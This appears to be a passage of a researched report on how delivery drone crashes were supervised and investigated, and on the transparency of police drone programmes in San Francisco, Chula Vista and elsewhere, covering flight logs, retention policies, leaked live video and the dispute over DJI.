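The customer had the best view of the Michigan crash. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo to a back garden in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that the customer realised the drone was underneath a wire and about to climb into it. The drone hit the fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and crashed into a neighbour's garage.

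When an Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable, the customer had a few seconds' warning and no way to stop the drone. It's not yet clear whether its sensors detected the cable, what its software did next, or whether anyone at Amazon was watching. The FAA is investigating. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents, relies entirely on press reports.

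A supervisor who saw only a symbol on a map could not have noticed a thin cable. One with live video might have, but would also have been able to see into private gardens. Wing gives nobody live video, which protects privacy but prevents its supervisors from looking for wires.

### When the pilot has full control

A drone pilot who is able to steer may still not prevent a collision. In one US case, a small drone hit a hot-air balloon that it was automatically following with its camera. The NTSB found no relevant fault in the drone, and the drone's pilot could control it at all times. The balloon's pilot saw the drone just before the collision but could not avoid it.

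Three people were assigned to a British drone test flight: a remote pilot, someone at the command unit and an observer. According to CHIRP, a UK programme that collects aviation safety reports, the team was testing an update that let the drone follow a target visually. The software commanded more thrust than the drone needed, the team lost control, and the drone came down on two unoccupied parked planes. The operator identified both human and technical causes and made thirteen safety changes.

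These cases show that a pilot needs more than a working control link. The pilot must also recognise the danger, have time to respond and choose the right command.

### Why people notice rare faults late

People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Their attention declines during a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and after many safe flights they come to expect another. Better automation can make the problem worse, because supervisors see fewer faults and get less practice dealing with them.

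Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supervisor oversees 200 flights per shift and that a dangerous fault occurs once in every 100,000 flights. The supervisor would see one every 500 shifts, or about once in two years of full-time work. If the system also raised a false alarm on one flight in a hundred, it would produce 1,000 false alarms for every dangerous fault. After dismissing hundreds of false alarms, the supervisor might well dismiss the real one.

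The more drones a supervisor watches, the longer it takes to check them all. At three seconds per drone, checking 8 drones takes 24 seconds and checking 20 takes a minute. If a problem were as brief as the one in Zurich, a supervisor of 8 drones would look at the affected drone before its motors stopped, but a supervisor of 20 would have only about a 40% chance of doing so.

Waiting for alerts avoids this delay, but then the human depends on the system they are supposed to check. A fault the software can't recognise, such as the false landing in Oregon, may produce no alert.

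These crashes are better evidence that supervisors lacked information and time than that they weren't paying attention. None of the investigations found that a supervisor had overlooked a visible warning. In Zurich the screen didn't show the vibration, and in Arizona nobody has published what the screen showed.

### What a supervisor can still do

Defenders of human supervision can reply that it shouldn't be judged by whether it can stop a crash in the last few seconds. A supervisor can ground the other drones, call the emergency services and tell people on the ground what has happened. These tasks take minutes and don't require manual control of the drone.

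The crashes support this reply. In Arizona, grounding the fleet would have prevented the second collision. The first drone's battery came loose and caught fire, so somebody also had to call for help. In Michigan, the drone got tangled in power lines, and the electricity company cut power to a nearby home to remove it. A supervisor who knew the drone's last position could have warned the company sooner than a passer-by could.

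A supervisor expected to ground a fleet needs clear authority to do so and a rule for when to use it. One simple rule would be that when a drone vanishes, no other drone flies the same route until someone has checked it. Software could apply this rule automatically. A human would then be most useful in deciding when it is safe to resume flights, which is hard to automate because it may involve calling a building site or sending someone to look.

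The STSB put more emphasis on improving the drones than on adding human control. Its seven recommendations to the Swiss aviation regulator covered the parachute, the warning signal, the force of impact, software bulletins, controlled landings, weather limits and spare motors, and none called for more supervisors or manual steering.

Its argument for spare motors included a calculation. If one motor fails on average every 1,600 hours, a drone with four motors will suffer a failure about every 400 hours, and any failure brings it down. A drone with six can usually fly on with five, so the STSB estimated the chance that two would fail in the same hour:

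6/1,600 × 5/1,600 = 1/85,333

On these figures, two extra motors reduce the risk about two hundredfold. The calculation assumes that motors fail independently, but a bird, a cable or a software error could affect several at once. The MK30 in Michigan still crashed after losing one of its six propellers, though it had also caught on a cable.

According to the STSB, software that could isolate a faulty sensor would also have kept the drone under control for longer, giving the flight director more time to end the flight safely.

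### Who explained the crashes

Aviation Today (2019) reported that Swiss Post's flights stopped indefinitely after the May 2019 crash. Seven weeks later, the STSB published an interim report that made recommendations on the parachute and the warning signal. Its final report includes graphs of the sensor readings and photographs of the broken rope, so an outsider can follow the reasoning and find weak points, such as the two-second fall.

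The STSB also published a reply in which the Swiss aviation regulator admitted that both it and Matternet had missed the parachute fault when they reviewed the design. A person with a checklist could have prevented the hard landing months before take-off, although no flight director could have done so during the flight.

Matternet then added a second parachute rope, covered the sharp edge, fitted a louder siren and lowered the drone's top speed by 20%. It also introduced software that checks every flight log for errors. It switched to two motion sensors cushioned against vibration and kept the third as a backup, whereas the STSB described all three as in use at once. Matternet's published list of changes, which the company calls non-exhaustive, includes no new commands for the flight director.

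In the days after the Arizona collisions, Amazon was residents' main source of information. It paused its flights and announced the next day that they would resume on Friday, two days after the crash. According to Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, the company said it had completed an internal review, but the federal investigations had only just begun. The review may have been sound, but people living under the route had to rely on Amazon's account of it.

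The NTSB later published the flight times and positions, which is how outsiders know about the seven-minute gap. By August 2026, it had not published a probable cause.

Even an official report may depend heavily on the company. In February 2025, an MK30 crashed in Oregon during a test of how it would respond to an obstacle in the delivery area. The analysis in the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) starts from what the operator reported, and a copy of the same report, NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025), says that the agency did not travel to the scene. That was a reasonable use of limited staff for a test crash without injuries, but the report is weaker evidence than an investigation in which outsiders examine the wreckage and data themselves.

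After the December 2024 crashes, Amazon paused commercial drone deliveries in January 2025, and the FAA approved changes to the drone's altitude sensing on 12 March. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that an Amazon spokesperson declined to describe how the altitude systems worked but said that a wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. The public had no way to examine that claim, although the FAA did.

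The Swiss approach also has drawbacks. The final report took four years, and by then the regulator had approved the changes and let flights resume. The STSB aims to prevent accidents and expressly does not assign blame or liability, so a resident could not learn from its reports who would pay for a damaged roof.

### How people reacted

Swiss Post responded to the May crash by publicly demanding improvements from Matternet, the manufacturer it had hired, according to DroneDJ. This may have reassured people that someone was holding Matternet to account, but it also distanced Swiss Post from a service it had chosen to run under its own name.

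The Arizona collisions soon became part of the argument over Part 108. Flying reports that AOPA, the pilots' association, told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes suggested a systemic problem. But local police said it was the first drone collision reported to them since deliveries began in the area in November 2024, according to DroneXL (2025).

After the Michigan crash, Amazon told reporters that the drone had "landed on a resident's garage", according to *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes on House* (LampLighter, 2026). The neighbour, whose roof had lost shingles, warned that rain would now come through. Amazon also said that such incidents were extremely rare and that it completed nearly 6,000 deliveries a day. A large number of safe flights is relevant to the risk, but the neighbour can't learn from it what went wrong or whether it could happen again.

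IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026) reports that the crash renewed some residents' complaints about noise. Because a crash can draw attention to older grievances, public anger afterwards is an imperfect measure of lost trust in the drone's safety.

Nobody appears to have surveyed the same residents before and after any of these crashes, so it's impossible to say whether the detailed Swiss findings restored more trust than Amazon's brief statements. The poll after the Gatwick disruption suggests that a single event can damage public opinion, but it did not test how opinion recovers.

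### What accident records leave out

Accident records are biased against supervisors because they omit the failures that supervisors caught. If supervisors stopped 99 out of 100 dangerous flights, the records would contain only the one they missed, and a reader might conclude that supervision never works. The same bias applies to automatic systems, since the records also omit a drone that stops for a crane.

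Accident records also cover crashes unevenly. The NTSB declined to investigate an MK30 incident in Waco, Texas, although the FAA opened an inquiry. Minor crashes may never reach an investigator, depending on the reporting rules. The Oregon crashes happened during tests, when engineers try new software, so they are weak evidence of how often drones fail in ordinary service.

The records also seldom include the number of flights or hours flown, which readers need to compare services. The Swiss programme is a partial exception, with two crashes in a little over 3,000 deliveries, or about one in 1,500. With only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 400 to one in 12,000. Even that range is rough, because the May crash happened on an empty return flight, which may not count as a delivery.

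Crashes in the news and Amazon's delivery figures are not enough to calculate a reliable crash rate. The figure of 6,000 deliveries a day, which would come to about 2.2 million a year, is recent, and there is no public count of every crash, emergency landing and near miss.

To judge whether supervisors prevent accidents, outsiders would need to know how often supervisors intervened, why, and what the drone would otherwise have done. They would also need to know when intervening made things worse. Operators could collect much of this from their flight logs and control-room records.

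## Who can see the data from drones in service

Outsiders need operators' own records to judge how well a drone service is supervised. The best examples of disclosure in practice are the lists of drone flights that some US police departments publish. Journalists have used these lists to find out where police drones fly, including over protests. The lists are much less useful to a resident who wants to know what a camera recorded and who has watched the video.

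### The spread of first-responder drones

Chula Vista, a city near San Diego, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018. At first the drones had to stay within a mile of the police station, according to Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times*, but in March 2021 the police received federal permission to fly them across the whole city. The drones went to reports of armed people and to complaints about shoplifting and loud music.

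Other departments need similar permission from the FAA before they can run a drone as first responder programme. Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, used a list released under freedom-of-information law to count the agencies with this permission. More than 1,000 police, fire and other public safety agencies had received waivers by February 2026, after the FAA simplified the process in April 2025. The FAA had granted 976 waivers from 2018 until the change, according to the copy of the article on Techdirt. The pace rose from about 12 a month to at least 100.

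A waiver allows an agency to start a drone programme, but it doesn't show that the agency has bought a drone or oblige it to tell the public about its flights. By 3 September 2026, AH Datalytics' *Law Enforcement Drone Flight Log*, a site that collects the logs police publish, covered 182 agencies in 32 states and 294,652 flights averaging about 16 minutes. AH Datalytics treats every count as a minimum because agencies choose which flights to publish.

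### San Francisco's flight log

San Francisco police began using drones after voters approved Proposition E, a package of policing measures, in March 2024. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argue that the programme has since outgrown its written policy. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has repeatedly opposed the programme. The flight numbers that Lipton and Hussain give show how fast it has grown:

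| Period | Flights | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May to December 2024 | About 350 | 47 |
| January to August 2025 | More than 1,100 | 140 |
| January to May 2026 | More than 3,500 | 700 |

Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025) reports that the San Francisco police accepted a $9.4 million donation to help expand their drone programme and add ten launch sites.

The department publishes a log of these flights every month. The entries for 1 and 2 August 2025 include three flights with the same case number and the description "narcotics sales" (San Francisco Police Department, 2025). They lasted 31, 36 and 24 minutes and took place around three different locations. A reader can work out that police flew drones for about an hour and a half for one drug investigation, but not whom they watched or whether they made an arrest.

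According to the San Francisco Police Department's description of the dataset, operators used to type the reason for a flight in their own words, but since 1 September 2025 they have chosen from a short list: criminal investigation, training or test, major or critical incident, and fire or mutual aid. The department says this makes the data more systematic, but it also makes the reason less informative. One flight listed as a "criminal investigation" on 11 April 2026 has the event description "demo / protest", and others under the same heading were for a missing adult and a welfare check.

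In November 2026, *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* (Bultman, 2026) reported that the flight records contained vague and missing data. In AH Datalytics' *San Francisco Police Department, CA*, about 12% of the 7,481 flights up to 30 June 2026 have no case number and 27% have no event description. Some of these gaps are harmless, since a training flight has no case. But the gaps would limit what a resident could learn from the log about a particular drone.

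| What a resident might ask | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Was a police drone near my street that day? | The date, and the nearest intersection or block |
| Was it the one I saw at 9 p.m.? | No take-off times |
| Why was it there? | A broad purpose, and for 73% of flights a short event description |
| Did it pass over my garden? | No route |
| Who was flying it, and did software or a person choose the route? | Nothing |
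| Did it record me, and who watched the video? | Nothing |

Some of these omissions protect people's privacy. The department rounds locations to an intersection or block so that readers can't identify victims or suspects. It also says it leaves out incidents involving juveniles, although the log has an entry for a missing juvenile on 23 May 2026. Take-off times would reveal less than addresses, and would let residents match the log to drones they saw.

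The department also has no outside check on whether the log is complete. The drone's operator writes each entry before the end of the shift, and the manager of the drone programme approves it for publication.

### Counts that don't agree

The department's published totals are hard to reconcile. It reported 1,122 drone deployments for 2025, according to *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (San Francisco Public Defender's Office, 2026). If the log has 7,481 flights, with about 350 in 2024 and 3,500 in the first five months of 2026, roughly 3,600 remain for 2025 and June 2026. Even if June was unusually busy, 2025 must have had more than twice as many flights as reported deployments.

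There may be an innocent explanation. One deployment can involve several flights, as in the narcotics case. The total of 1,122 is also close to the EFF's count for January to August, so it may cover only part of the year. Still, the supervisors who oversee the programme should not have to guess. They approved the department's 2025 report, and if they relied on that total, they would have had a poor idea of the programme's scale.

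Logs can also show which neighbourhoods drones fly over most. *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026) found that flights were concentrated in the Mission, South of Market and the Tenderloin. This matters for what Dolata and Schwabe called distributive justice, but it doesn't prove unfairness, because police may simply receive more emergency calls from those areas. The city also publishes its calls for service, so a researcher could compare these with the flight logs to see whether similar calls bring a drone more often in some neighbourhoods than in others.

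### What the police want to be allowed to do

The San Francisco Police Department has been rewriting its drone rules, General Order 10.12. The June 2026 draft, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, would have let police use drones "in any situation in which a member may be deployed", apart from a short list of banned uses such as harassment and personal business. It would also have let an operator close an emergency call without an officer going to the scene.

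The San Francisco Police Department's February draft stated that sworn officers "shall" operate the drones, but its June draft weakened this to "should". The change would allow civilian staff to operate them. Civilians might fly just as well, but they don't have an officer's powers and aren't subject to the same disciplinary system.

The June draft would handle recordings as follows:

- Police would keep video relevant to a criminal, civil or administrative matter for at least two years.
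- They would delete other video, which they call "public footage", within 30 days. City law lets a captain or more senior officer keep it longer for an open criminal investigation.
- The programme manager could share video with partner agencies under existing laws and agreements.
- The department's lawyers and the city attorney would consider requests from the public for video.

Lipton and Hussain object that these safeguards are vague and that the policy could permit general surveillance of the whole city. The public defender, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California and 13 other groups made a more detailed case in a letter to the police commission, the civilian body that approves the department's rules. They distinguish between sending a drone to a reported incident and sending one on patrol. An incident limits where the drone should go, what officers should look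 for and when they should stop. On patrol, police can film people first and look for a reason to investigate them afterwards.

The letter lists five Californian police departments that rule out using drones for patrols or random surveillance: Chula Vista, Corona, Culver City, Bakersfield and Woodland. These examples weaken the argument that a drone programme needs unlimited authority to be useful, but they don't show that the limits work. A department can promise to fly drones only to incidents and still send them to very minor ones, as Chula Vista's did for loud music.

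The groups also dispute whether the department had permission for its existing flights. A California law, AB 481, classifies drones as military equipment and requires elected officials to approve each type of use in advance. The list of uses that the city's Board of Supervisors approved in 2024 did not include patrols. In mid-2026 the board passed a resolution allowing the uses in the department's latest annual report, but the groups argue in their letter that state law requires an ordinance passed before the flights take place.

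Some of this criticism had an effect. The commission postponed its decision in September, and on 14 October it approved an amended version by 5 votes to 1. According to *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026), the new text bars "general surveillance" and requires a warrant if police use a drone specifically to look inside a home or an enclosed private yard. It still allows flights for "public safety", which could cover many kinds of flight. The supervisors must approve the policy before it takes effect.

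By contrast, a separate policy proposed for all city departments allowed them to store and share more raw data and loosened the rules on identifying information, according to Bultman's *San Francisco relaxing restrictions on drones* (2026). *SF drone surveillance* (SF Bay View, 2026) reports that by July 2026, a city technology committee had adopted an amended version that gave departments 180 days to comply.

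### How the police defend the programme

San Francisco police say drones help them arrive sooner and with a better idea of what is happening. Melendez and Myers watched an operator in the department's control centre follow a reportedly stolen minivan through the streets. The operator told officers which lane it was in and that the driver seemed to be alone. When the driver parked, undercover officers moved in. Drones let police follow a car without a high-speed chase, which benefits everyone on the road.

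KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026) quotes an SFPD officer who credits drones with a large part in reducing crime. The department reported a 25% fall in crime in 2025 and a further 20% fall so far in 2026. But police introduced number-plate cameras and other surveillance technology over the same period, and crime can fall for reasons unrelated to policing. To estimate the drones' contribution, researchers would need to compare similar calls with and without a drone, or similar districts that received drones at different times.

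San Francisco's Department of Police Accountability, a city agency that investigates complaints against officers, recommended public meetings in every police district, partly because they could strengthen trust. In the San Francisco Police Department's *DGO 10.12 DPA Rec Grid and SFPD Responses*, the police declined and answered that the 54% vote for Proposition E already showed strong community support and trust. The vote gave the police legal authority, but it covered several policing measures at once and took place before the programme's first flight, so it can't show whether residents trust how the police have used the drones since.

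Proposition E requires community engagement before the commission considers a change in police policy, unless the police chief waives it. In June, the chief wrote to the commission about this requirement in the San Francisco Police Department's *DGO 10.12* (2026), and the public defender's letter confirms that the chief waived it. Residents could still send written comments and speak at the commission. One resident asked the department to publish a procedure for complaints about its equipment, as expected under AB 481. The department passed the request to its website staff and did not add it to the draft.

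### Live video on an open link

While the department was drafting these rules, outsiders could watch live video from its drones. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Five Live SFPD Drone Feeds Were Publicly Available Online for Six Months* that the security researchers Sam Curry and Maik Robert found a web link to video from five San Francisco police drones in mid-June 2026. Somebody at the department had apparently created the link without a password and set it to expire after a year. It had been open for about six months when the researchers told the manufacturer, Skydio, which quickly closed it.

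The researchers had saved colour and thermal video from 20 flights. The footage showed arrests and searches, but also the faces of dozens of bystanders and views from above through apartment windows. In one clip, the camera zoomed in on a young person sitting alone on a roof with headphones on. The feeds also exposed the names and email addresses of drone pilots.

The police said the researchers had obtained the link improperly, while the researchers said they had bypassed no security measures. At the commission's September hearing, a police captain admitted that the department didn't know whether anyone else had watched, as 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026) reports.

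That admission shows the limits of an assurance the police had given their overseers. When the Department of Police Accountability asked for explicit controls on access to footage, the police replied that their storage system, evidence.com, keeps thorough records of who opens each file. Those records are valuable, but they cover only video in the storage system and can't show who watches a live stream through a link that requires no login. A full audit would have to cover every way video leaves the drone, including streams, downloads and shared links.

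The incident also suggests that putting a human in charge of a drone doesn't guarantee privacy, since a pilot can protect people from a collision and still point the camera at someone on a roof. Trained officers were flying these drones, and a human decision, not a software fault, seems to have exposed the video.

### The fight over Chula Vista's video

In 2021, Arturo Castañares, the publisher of *La Prensa San Diego*, used California's public records law to ask the city of Chula Vista for all the video its police drones had recorded in March of that year. The city refused, arguing that the law exempts records of police investigations and that reviewing and blurring so much video would be too much work. Castañares sued, and a trial judge sided with the city.

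An appeal court partly reversed this decision in *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023). It ruled that drone video is not automatically exempt just because police recorded it, and it sorted the footage into three categories:

1. **Video in an investigation file.** The police can withhold it.
2. **Video of an investigation that never had a file.** If police sent the drone to find out whether someone was breaking the law, they can withhold this too.
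3. **Video of a factual inquiry.** If police only wanted to know what was happening, and had no reason to suspect a crime, the exemption for investigations doesn't apply. The court's examples included a mountain lion in a neighbourhood and a stranded motorist.

The court sent the case back to the trial court without ordering the city to release any particular video. The city would have to sort its recordings, and could still argue that releasing the third category was too burdensome or would invade people's privacy. The California Supreme Court declined to review the ruling.

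These categories make sense for protecting investigations but work less well for protecting privacy. The police can most easily withhold video of suspected crimes, where the public may have the strongest interest in checking police conduct. They may have to release video of people who weren't suspected of anything. A stranded motorist may not mind, but someone whose family asked the police to check on them during a mental-health crisis probably would.

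Releasing all drone footage would let the public see whether officers zoomed in on bedrooms or followed people without a reason. It would also repeat, on a larger scale, the harm done to the young person on the San Francisco roof. If the police choose what to release, they can avoid that harm but also hide their mistakes. San Francisco police already post selected drone videos on social media to show that the technology works, and viewers cannot tell how typical those flights are.

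Police may also delete footage before anyone requests it. Under a 30-day retention limit like San Francisco's, someone who asked on 15 April for all of March's video could find that police had already deleted most of the ordinary footage from the first half of the month.

### Ways to check the police without publishing everything

Several measures give outsiders part of what they would learn from the video while exposing fewer people.

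| Measure | What it lets outsiders check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flight log without video | How often, where and why police fly | Police write the entries, and a route may end at a caller's home |
| Redacted video | How officers used the camera | Blurring takes time, and clothes or a front door can still identify someone |
| Access log | Who opened, shared or deleted a recording | It misses anyone who watches through an open link |
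| Outside audit | Whether the video matches the stated reason for the flight | The public has to trust the auditor |
| Fixed deletion date | Whether police keep ordinary video longer than they promised | It can destroy evidence of misconduct |

According to Reason, the magazine WIRED analysed nearly 10,000 Chula Vista flights using more than 22.3 million recorded positions. That is an average of over 2,000 positions per flight, enough to show where a drone travelled and where it lingered. Los Angeles police also publish flight paths. By contrast, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Philadelphia police had not disclosed any flight paths by April 2026, and that the public could learn little about whether police had shared drone video with immigration authorities.

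A deletion deadline isn't enough unless someone checks that it is met. San Francisco's police accountability agency found in an earlier audit that officers had kept recordings of a 2003 anti-war demonstration long after a two-year limit. The police replied that files from that period aren't comparable to modern digital storage. That may be true, but automatic deletion still depends on how staff label each video. If an officer marks ordinary footage as evidence, it must be kept for at least two years instead of being deleted within 30 days.

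An outside auditor could test both the labels and the flights by watching a random sample. Suppose that police misuse the camera on 2% of flights. If an auditor picks 150 flights at random, the chance of finding at least one such case is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

San Francisco's flights last about 17 minutes on average, so an auditor could realistically watch 150 of the 700 flights each month, which would take around 42 hours, or one working week. That sample would not reliably catch rare abuses. If misuse occurred on 0.2% of flights, the sample would include a case only 26% of the time. The auditor would have to choose the flights before the 30-day limit, from a list that the police couldn't edit. The manufacturer's cloud account records each launch, so it could provide a second list to compare with the police log.

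In the letter, the public defender asks police to take some of these measures by recording which investigation justifies keeping a video, reviewing that decision periodically and keeping a complete audit trail of any transfer. The department told its overseers that it would put audit criteria in an internal unit order instead of the general policy. The programme manager, who also runs the flights, is responsible for making sure that audits happen, so this isn't an independent check.

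### Vendors and other agencies

Police video often passes through companies that the public didn't choose. Skydio could close San Francisco's open link because the stream ran through its service. This helped, but it also shows that the manufacturer has some control over access to a police department's video.

A city can limit that control in its contract. A Santa Ana commissioner named Perea recommended barring the drone provider from selling data or using video without authorisation, citing concern about federal immigration enforcement, according to city records. The UC Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center set out to identify enforceable safeguards Berkeley should have in place if it approves first-responder drones, and a rule on vendor access could be one of them.

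Sharing between agencies is harder to control than a vendor's access. If San Francisco deletes a video after 30 days but has already sent a copy to another agency, that agency may keep it for years under its own rules. In the letter, the public defender cites number-plate readers as a warning. The EFF and the ACLU alleged in September 2025 that San Francisco police had given agencies in Georgia and Texas direct access to their number-plate database, and that some searches referred to immigration enforcement. Drone video could be shared in the same way. The public defender therefore wants any agency that receives it to accept San Francisco's limits on searching, keeping and passing it on.

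### The dispute over DJI

US officials have worried most about drone data reaching a foreign manufacturer. DJI, a Chinese company, is the world's largest drone maker. The San Francisco Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Proposed Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* lists DJI's Mavic 3 Enterprise among the department's drones. US security agencies warned in 2024 that Chinese law could force companies like DJI to give data to the Chinese government.

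DJI says customers decide whether to share their data. Its drones store video on a memory card, and a setting called Local Data Mode cuts the flight app's connection to the internet. In 2024, the company also stopped US customers from syncing flight records to its servers.

Both sides can cite security audits. In 2020, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested three DJI models for a US drone-services company and found no evidence that they sent data to DJI or to China. The same year, the security firm Synacktiv found that one of DJI's Android apps could install new software without going through Google's app store, and another firm, GRIMM, confirmed this. These findings are compatible because the audits covered different products, and Booz Allen Hamilton examined where data went during its tests, while Synacktiv examined what DJI could make the app do later. An audit also can't guarantee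 how a drone will behave after a software update.

In December 2025, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, added foreign-made drones, including DJI's, to its Covered List of equipment considered a security threat. New models on the list can't get the approval they need to be sold in the US. The decision did not ground drones that police already owned.

Replacing a Chinese drone with an American one removes one possible route for data to reach a foreign government, but it doesn't solve the other problems. The San Francisco drones on the open link came from Skydio, a US company. Local storage also has a drawback. Video that never leaves a memory card is safer from the manufacturer, but anyone holding the card can copy it without leaving a trace, while a well-run cloud account would record who opened the file. A department that keeps video offline therefore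 needs another way to show who has handled it.

### Does disclosure change what residents think?

Researchers can count how many police departments publish flight logs, how many fields in those logs are blank and how long police keep video, but these numbers don't measure trust. Nobody appears to have surveyed the same residents before and after their police began publishing flight data, or compared similar towns with and without a public log.

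Published data may lower trust at first. IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests* reports that software engineer John Wiseman used public records to show that Los Angeles police had flown drones at least 31 times over a January protest against immigration enforcement and 32 times over a "No Kings" rally in March. The department had presented the programme as an emergency service. In San Francisco, Gazetteer SF searched police logs and found flights over large gatherings that police had labelled "command authorized special event". Operators now choose from four purposes that do not include that label, so similar flights may be harder to find.

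A resident who trusted these departments less after reading such reports might be judging them more accurately, which Lee and See call better calibrated trust. A transparency programme can therefore succeed without making the police more popular. A department that publishes a log only to improve its image has a reason to stop when the log contains something embarrassing.

The clearest effects so far have been on institutions. In San Francisco, flight counts, the leaked video and objections from community groups were all presented to the commission as it delayed the new policy and then added a ban on general surveillance. The order of events doesn't prove which of these changed commissioners' minds. Only six people voted in October, so the vote can't show whether residents' opinions had changed.

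Hundreds of agencies now have permission to start first-responder drone programmes, and they will begin publishing logs at different times, if they publish them at all. Researchers could use these differences to study whether publishing logs affects public trust. They could survey residents in several cities before the first log appears and again a year later, and use cities without a log for comparison. They would need to ask whether people had seen the log or heard about it in the news, because a log is unlikely to change the opinions of people who don't know about it.
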